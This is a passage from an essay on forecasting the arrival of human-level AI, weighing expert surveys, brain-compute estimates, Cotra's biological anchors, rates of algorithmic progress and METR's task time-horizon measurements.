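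If a field has covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years, the rest will take another 380 years at the same rate. If it has covered 10%, the rest will take 180. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts later calculated the date implied by each answer and found a median of 2392.

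This was odd, because surveys that asked researchers for a date were getting answers of thirty or forty years. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that Hanson's small sample might have come from slow subfields or from researchers who were hard to impress. But Hanson's question also has advantages, as AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) points out. It asks experts about the past of their own subject, which they know well, and leaves less room for optimism about their future work. However, it is hard for them to turn what they have seen into a percentage.

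A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers repeated the method on a larger scale. Each respondent named a subfield, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated how much of the remaining distance to human ability it had covered in that time. The 107 usable answers implied a median date of 2056, more than three centuries earlier than Hanson's. Respondents gave the same date when asked directly for the year with even odds of HLMI.

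Experience explains part of the difference. Hanson had asked only people with about twenty years in their field. The 2016 survey included just eight such people, and their answers implied a median of 2162, while the 69 respondents with less than ten years' experience implied 2044. AI Impacts suggests this could be because newcomers overrate recent progress, or because most of the progress really was recent.

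The second effect can be large. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 15% in the next five. A researcher who was there for all 20 years has seen progress of 1% a year, which implies 80 more years at the same rate. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen 3% a year, which implies 27. Both have described the past correctly, but if the field is still speeding up, both estimates are too long. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield had accelerated.

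Language is the clearest case where the long estimates failed. In 2013 Cardie estimated that language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in twenty years, which implied another 80 years. In 2016 Henry Kautz told Hanson that it had come only 10% of the way, which implied another 180, but added that progress had noticeably accelerated in the last five years. By 2025 GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The experts may have judged the previous twenty years quite well, but the rate of progress was changing.

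Anyone who dismisses the survey entirely still has to explain the slow subfields. AI Impacts' calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human ability. Under a strict definition, it arrives only when the weakest necessary skill reaches human ability, which could be much later. If the definition includes physical work, Dollar's answer about robotic grasping matters more than the median.

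### What an answer in months or centuries would require

For human-level AI to be only months away, the remaining gap must be very small or the doublings very fast. At six months per doubling, a year allows two doublings, so the gap could be no more than fourfold. Closing a thousandfold gap in six months would take a doubling every 18 days, which is less time than a large training run usually takes. Someone would also need to have already found any new idea the system requires. An answer in months probably means that a company has already trained the system or is training it now, and that only testing and improvement remain.

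If growth continues at anything like this speed, the gap to human-level AI is too small to take centuries to close. A hundred years of six-month doublings would multiply a quantity by about 10⁶⁰, which is ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth, and no sensible estimate of the gap is that large. The effort would take centuries only if growth slowed almost to a stop, perhaps because of a great war or a lasting ban on AI research. If each doubling took ten years, for example, even a thousandfold gap would take a century to close.

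Human-level AI could also take centuries if it requires an ability that scale cannot supply and that nobody works out how to build. This is harder to rule out than a slowdown, which would show in the figures for computing power within a few years, because a missing idea might not show there at all. Cyc's rule count kept rising for decades without bringing general intelligence any closer.

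## Can the date be worked out from computing power?

Computing power is a better measure of progress than Cyc's rules were, because AI has repeatedly become more capable as companies used more of it. To predict a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much computing power human-level AI requires. For decades, forecasters usually estimated this from the brain, the only working example of human-level intelligence.

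### Matching the brain

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, because researchers understood roughly what it does. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs around 100 instructions for each detection. Matching a retina therefore takes about 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is some 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴, and Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. In a 2005 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶. He expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by about 2020, and a machine to pass for a person in conversation by 2029.

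Joseph Carlsmith reviewed estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain for Open Philanthropy in 2020. One method multiplies the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between nerve cells) by the 0.1 to 1 signals each receives per second, and then by 1 to 100 operations per signal. The result is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. If hardware speed doubles every two years, going from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ takes about 27 years, so the estimated date can vary by that much.

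The hardware arrived roughly on time, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. Muehlhauser reported in 2016 that, by Moravec's method, computing power equal to a brain's was already available for about $3 an hour. Since 2022 a single high-end AI chip has been able to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's middle figure. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the obstacle. He quotes the remark that we have probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but still can't build a tiny robot that finds its own energy and builds a home with others in the wild.

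### Cotra's biological anchors

Modern AI gets its software from training, so in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computing power it would take to train, rather than run, a sufficiently capable system. Her report forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A typical example is a program that can replace most professionals who work at a computer.

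Cotra estimated the requirement from several quantities in biology that might be about right, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. The table shows her figures in rounded form, assuming 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
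| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, after hours or days | 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | The activity of all animals' nervous systems over about a billion years | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that even these amounts would not be enough.

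The lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ operations, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds. It assumes a computer can learn as efficiently as a child, so Cotra gave it little weight. GPT-4's training probably passed that total in 2022 without producing human-level AI.

The neural-network anchors assume a network that performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times Carlsmith's middle figure, to allow for a less efficient design than the brain's. By the scaling results known in 2020, a network that large would need on the order of 10¹⁵ rounds of practice. If each round lasts a second, training takes about 10³¹ operations. If the network has to run for an hour before its performance can be scored, training takes 3,600 times as many.

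The genome holds about 750 million bytes. Allowing one lifetime of brain activity for each byte gives roughly 10³³ operations. The evolution anchor is instead based on all the computation that nervous systems performed while human intelligence evolved, most of which took place in tiny worms.

Three trends then determine when a company can afford a training run of the required size. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. She expected the largest run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached about 1% of American GDP.

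The medium-horizon anchor shows how these assumptions produce a date. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, so the gap to 10³⁵ was 10¹², or about 40 doublings. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander puts Cotra's expected growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 6.5 months. At that rate, 40 doublings would take almost 22 years, until about 2042. But spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, and if growth fell to 2.5-fold a year after 2030, the gap would close in about 2046.

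Combining all the anchors gave a median near 2050 for transformative AI. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because she now thought a less capable system, one that could automate AI research, would be enough.

### Does the brain tell us anything about the requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that this kind of calculation never works. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because computers use energy in a completely different way from brains. Yudkowsky thought they also use computation in a completely different way. He also expected researchers to find a new method that could not be predicted from smooth trends in algorithms. If existing methods would pay off only in the 2050s, people would work hard to find something better before then.

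Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting limits than for picking a year. Evolution found human intelligence by blind trial and error, so engineers who can direct their search should need less computation than evolution did. The argument is reasonable, but the limit is not firm, because the 10⁴¹ figure counts only nervous systems. A computer that repeated the process would also have to simulate the animals' environment.

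In Cotra's defence, Alexander argues that the exact anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He adds that no wholly new method has yet replaced the one Cotra was extrapolating. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that Yudkowsky's criticism still holds, because the hard part is estimating how much computing power is required, and Cotra got that seriously wrong. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised her model, discarded the biological anchors and used his own estimate of the requirement.

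Yudkowsky's argument is stronger. The anchors run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, and no experiment has shown that the answer lies near the middle of that range. Cotra's average could be right, but the biological comparisons give little reason to think so. Her other premise, that effective compute would grow steadily and make AI more capable, has held up much better.

### Replacing the brain with scaling laws

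In 2023 the research group Epoch AI published a "direct approach" that doesn't need an estimate of the brain's computing power. It uses scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs. They relate a language model's size and the amount of text it learns from to its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect predictor would not know exactly what a person will write next.

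The excess above this minimum measures how far the model's writing differs from people's. If the excess is *e* per token (a word or part of one), an ideal judge needs to read about 2.3/*e* tokens to identify the author with ten-to-one odds of being right. That is 23 tokens for an excess of 0.1 and 2,300 for an excess of 0.001. If nobody could tell a model's research papers from a scientist's, the model could presumably do much of that scientist's work. The forecaster therefore chooses a length of text, calculates the excess loss at which the model's text would be indistinguishable from a person's at that length, and uses the scaling law to find the compute required.

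The answer is extremely sensitive to the length of the indistinguishable text. Under a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, excess loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154, so making the text ten times longer takes about three million times as much compute (10^(1/0.154)). Epoch also has to guess how much worse a human judge is than an ideal one, and a tenfold error in that guess changes the compute estimate by the same factor.

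The standard may also be too strict, since a machine could do a scientist's job without imitating a scientist's prose. The approach is therefore better at finding a sufficient amount of compute than the minimum. It also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and can make it far more capable without making it better at predicting text.

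Recent figures show that a model's pretraining loss is only loosely connected to its abilities. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that they are key to understanding progress in AI. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the losses barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The jump in ability between those models came almost entirely from later stages of training. Yudkowsky, commenting on the graph of the losses, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

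Anthropic's data show the same pattern, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

Loss may also fall faster than capabilities improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured progress in capability has not sped up nearly as much. The change in loss may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. But if it is real, a forecaster who relied on loss alone would have underestimated progress before 2026 and perhaps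 overestimated it since.

### The number that Cotra got wrong

Cotra's forecasts of hardware prices and spending were close to what happened, but she underestimated algorithmic progress. Alexander's essay draws on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch's measurements. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year, when she had expected it to grow 3.6-fold. Over six years, effective compute would multiply by about 1.5 million at the actual rate and about 2,200 at the rate she expected.

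At growth of 10.7-fold a year, the same 10¹² gap closes in under 12 years, in about 2032 instead of 2042. Crox also put the measured rates into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development. The median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030 without any change to the biological assumptions.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a broad ability that nobody has yet built. Even without that adjustment, the study implied only a 1.7-fold gain a year. Alexander thinks the figure was low because matching an old result on an easy task leaves little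 room for further savings, much less than harder tasks do.

The error also shows why the model's stated uncertainty was too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had criticised it for treating the rates of algorithmic and hardware progress as fixed numbers.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

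The later measurements are uncertain too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, begin by putting models on a common scale, because models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests. They use 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assume that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the score rises with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Once every model has a value of *C*, researchers can ask how much less compute a newer model needed to reach the same value.

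The study's main estimate is a sixfold gain a year, or a doubling every 4.6 months, with a range of 2 to 50. Two other methods in the same study gave tenfold and twentyfold gains. Epoch AI's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these estimates with other results. An earlier study found a threefold gain, and so did *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The newsletter's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

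A few unusual models can badly distort these estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, mainly because xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI. Treating that difference as a month of progress would imply a gain of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a yearly gain of 16-fold to 60-fold from 2023 to 2025, but it may have a milder form of this problem. A commenter on the LessWrong copy says the result depends mainly on Grok and Meta's largest Llama model, which made up for poor efficiency with enormous amounts of compute.

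"Algorithmic progress" is also a misleading name, since much of the gain probably comes from better training data. Developers now filter their text carefully and can train a small model on the output of a larger one. The usual accounts leave out the larger model's compute, so the small one looks more efficient than it is.

Other gains depend on scale. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments that Epoch describes, it needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending this trend to 10²³ operations gives a more than 20,000-fold advantage, though that is very far beyond the data. If this is right, part of the measured yearly gain came from companies using an old idea at a larger scale rather than from new ideas.

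Cotra's method multiplies the growth of compute by the growth of efficiency, treating the two as independent. If efficiency gains depend on scale, a slowdown in physical compute would reduce both. Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* goes further, arguing that algorithms and data are "downstream of compute" and that many essential ideas existed long before anyone could test them properly.

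Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the problem is smaller inside AI companies. They probably measure their progress every few months, at nearly constant scale, so the growth of their training runs inflates the result only a little. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### What the 2026 models add

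On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released some of the missing data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models set new records, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress. The operation counts include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In early 2025 the company had said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model either, but that future models would be much bigger.

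"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. Some of the smaller models may have learned from these two, in which case the smaller models' totals understate the compute needed to produce them. Even so, the disclosure fits other evidence. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) had already noted that the models with the largest known pretraining runs did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of progress to algorithms. A sixfold yearly gain from algorithms and a 3.6-fold gain from compute imply a similar share, with algorithms accounting for 58% of the doublings.

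The disclosure also affects studies of algorithmic progress, which rely on outsiders' estimates of compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the estimates were too high mainly for recent models, algorithms have been improving even faster than the studies found.

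This is a serious problem for forecasts that count hardware. Someone who watched only the size of training runs would have missed more than half of recent progress and would now have little idea how close the leading models are to any given threshold. The next table starts with a run of 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026 and converts it into 2020 terms using six years of algorithmic gains. It then shows when effective compute would reach Cotra's medium-horizon anchor of 10³⁵ if physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year. Shortages of chips or electricity could prevent that growth.

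| Yearly gain from algorithms | Where the rate comes from | Effective compute in 2026, in 2020 terms | Reaches 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's assumption | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2039 |
| 2-fold | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 6 × 10²⁷ | 2035 |
| 3-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 7 × 10²⁸ | Late 2032 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 5 × 10³⁰ | Early 2030 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10³² | Late 2028 |
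| 50-fold | Top of Epoch AI's range | 2 × 10³⁶ | Already passed |

The last row conflicts with the fact that AI has not yet had the effects that Cotra's definition requires. Either algorithms have improved by less than 50-fold a year, or 10³⁵ operations are not enough. The row for 2028 is open to the same doubt, because 10³⁵ operations may not be enough there either. But with algorithms improving sixfold a year, a requirement a thousand times larger would delay the date by only two years and three months, provided that both trends continued.

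Sarma and colleagues report that estimates from compute-based models now centre on the 2030s, and they call for outsiders to test these models as rigorously as they would a climate model. The table supports dates in the late 2020s or 2030s only if we assume that enough effective compute will produce human-level AI, which none of these measurements can establish.

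## What does the length of tasks AI can finish say about the date?

Forecasters can also directly measure what AI systems do and how fast they improve. The best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI Futures Project called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

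METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses task length as its measure because AI agents, which work through a task step by step using tools, often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.

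Professionals with an average of about five years' experience then attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where no usable times existed, the researchers estimated the length. They ran each AI model about eight times on each task, and a program marked every run as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

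probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, σ is the S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each of six lengths, with these invented results:

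| Task length | Successes out of 10 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 81% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| 2 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 19% |

The best-fitting curve has a β of about 1.05. It crosses 50% at two hours and 80% at 32 minutes, which are the model's 50% and 80% horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses common misreadings of these numbers. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the task, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems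 don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

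In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at about seven months, but it was 131 days, or just over four months, for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the exact figure literally. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success and about three hours for 80%. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

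METR's new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

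### Extending the trend

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a working month and seven to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table also starts from Astra's working week, taken as 40 hours at 50% success. At the faster pace, task length doubles roughly every four months, and the long-run average is every seven months.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
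|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 4 months | After 14 months, July 2027 | After 28 months, September 2028 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 7 months | After 24 months, May 2028 | After 49 months, June 2030 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 4 months | After 8 months, May 2027 | After 23 months, August 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 7 months | After 14 months, November 2027 | After 40 months, January 2030 |

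The two starting points give similar dates, although METR used different tasks for them. In its first paper, METR projected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so progress has been faster than most of that range implied.

All these dates are for 50% success. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 2.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, so a forecaster who requires 80% has to add 10 months at the faster pace or 17 at the slower one. An employer who needs 99% would have to wait longer. METR has not measured 99% horizons, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

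### Why the curve might steepen

Some forecasters expect each doubling in the length of tasks AI can finish to take less time than the last, as the scenario *AI 2027* assumed. One argument is that someone who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one with few new skills, while going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks means learning to plan, check work and recover from mistakes. If AI fully acquires those skills, there may be no task length at which it typically fails.

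Under this assumption, the horizon can grow without limit by a fixed date, which is impossible if the doubling time stays constant. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take about 21 months instead of 28, and infinitely many take 40 months.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If it does, halving that chance doubles the horizon. But an agent that notices and repairs its errors can survive many more of them, so its horizon could grow faster than its error rate falls. Kwa and colleagues saw some of this when they examined failed runs. GPT-4 had got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 runs, and the later model o1 in 2 of 32. AI may also speed up the research that lengthens its own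 horizon, which is how the AI Futures Model uses the measure.

The evidence for a steepening curve is mixed. METR found that steady doubling fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The faster pace since then looks like steepening, but it could be a one-time increase. It came as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and they can't keep increasing its share of training forever.

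### How good are the measurements?

The January task set contained nothing longer than 30 hours and only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The November set has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks in the range that separated the leading models, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of those tasks were security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do.

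The choice of tasks changes the trend as well as the estimates for individual models. Replacing the first task set with the second cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

Human times are also noisy. In March 2026 METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses how uncertain the correction is.

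A different correction raises the horizons. METR averages only people's successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can look short because a few finished it quickly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures makes horizons 28 to 47% longer but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but the available data were not enough to test this.

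The fitting method can give a model a longer horizon when it performs worse. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened its curve and stretched it to the right. If it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowers the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Both figures are inside the original interval, which is wide enough to cover the results of most such choices.

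Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They estimated the relationship from data on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

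As with compute, an error in the doubling time affects a forecast more than an error in any single horizon. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the dates in the table move by one doubling, or four to seven months. Even the two ends of Opus 4.6's interval are only 3.6 doublings apart, which is 15 months at the faster pace.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic way to check the answer, which most jobs lack. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is some evidence that the trend carries over to real work, although even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

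How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the work. When METR tested models on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' results matched the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. METR therefore compares a model's horizon with what a new employee or freelancer could do in that time. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do what someone who knows the job does in a day.

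In other subjects METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This makes the date of human-level AI much harder to estimate, because it depends on the weakest necessary skill. A skill with a horizon a thousand times shorter than the leading one is ten doublings behind. At four to seven months per doubling, it will reach the leading skill's current horizon in three to six years.

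The November assessment tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress, as METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few tasks of this kind to calculate a reliable doubling time for judgement.

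*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. Faisal reports that the horizon on these tasks at 80% success was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements for the same models are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

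The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR's tasks are known to be possible, but some requests at work are too vague for anyone to fulfil, or need information that the AI cannot see. If more than a fifth of requests are like this, even a perfect worker can't reach 80% success, so there is no 80% horizon. A fair test would give human colleagues the same requests. Naam's point about speed is stronger. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but if AI's performance on real work keeps improving more slowly than the benchmark trend, the dates in the table are too early, even if METR's measurements are good.

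### Which horizon is human level?

Nobody knows how long a horizon human-level AI needs. A one-month horizon might be enough for many jobs, if managers can divide the work into month-long pieces and check each one. But founding a company or a new field of science may take years of connected decisions, in which early mistakes show up only late.

A strict forecaster might require AI to finish a task as long as a whole career, or about 80,000 hours. That is nine doublings more than a working month, which adds three years at the faster pace and a little over five at the slower one. So disagreement about the required length moves the date by only a few years. It is harder to settle whether length is the right thing to measure. GPT-5 could not store new long-term memories. An AI with that weakness might complete month-long programming tasks by keeping notes in files, yet never learn a job as an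 employee does. Its horizon on METR's tasks would show little sign of the problem.

### Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more subjects than the time horizon because it combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI uses a method from Ho and colleagues that puts models on a common scale even if they took different tests. If an old model and a newer one both took test A, and the newer one and the latest one both took test B, all three can be compared through the shared tests.

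A point on the scale corresponds to a change in the odds of success. If a ten-point rise takes a model from 50% to 73% on some benchmark, another ten points take it to 88%, and ten more to 95%. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the score to anything outside them, such as human working time, but this makes the score harder to interpret.

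The index has risen roughly twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration on three measures of progress but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because computers can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

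The index and the time horizon both indicate faster progress, but they are not fully independent evidence, since both rely largely on tasks with checkable answers and the same training methods improve both. Their agreement makes it less likely that a simple error in METR's data explains the apparent acceleration. It cannot show that progress has also accelerated in work that neither measures.

The index is even harder to turn into a date than the time horizon. A forecaster can extend the line to 2030, but no score on the index marks human level. Even the highest score so far doesn't mean a model can do an employee's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

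## How much does AI's own contribution to AI research shorten the wait?

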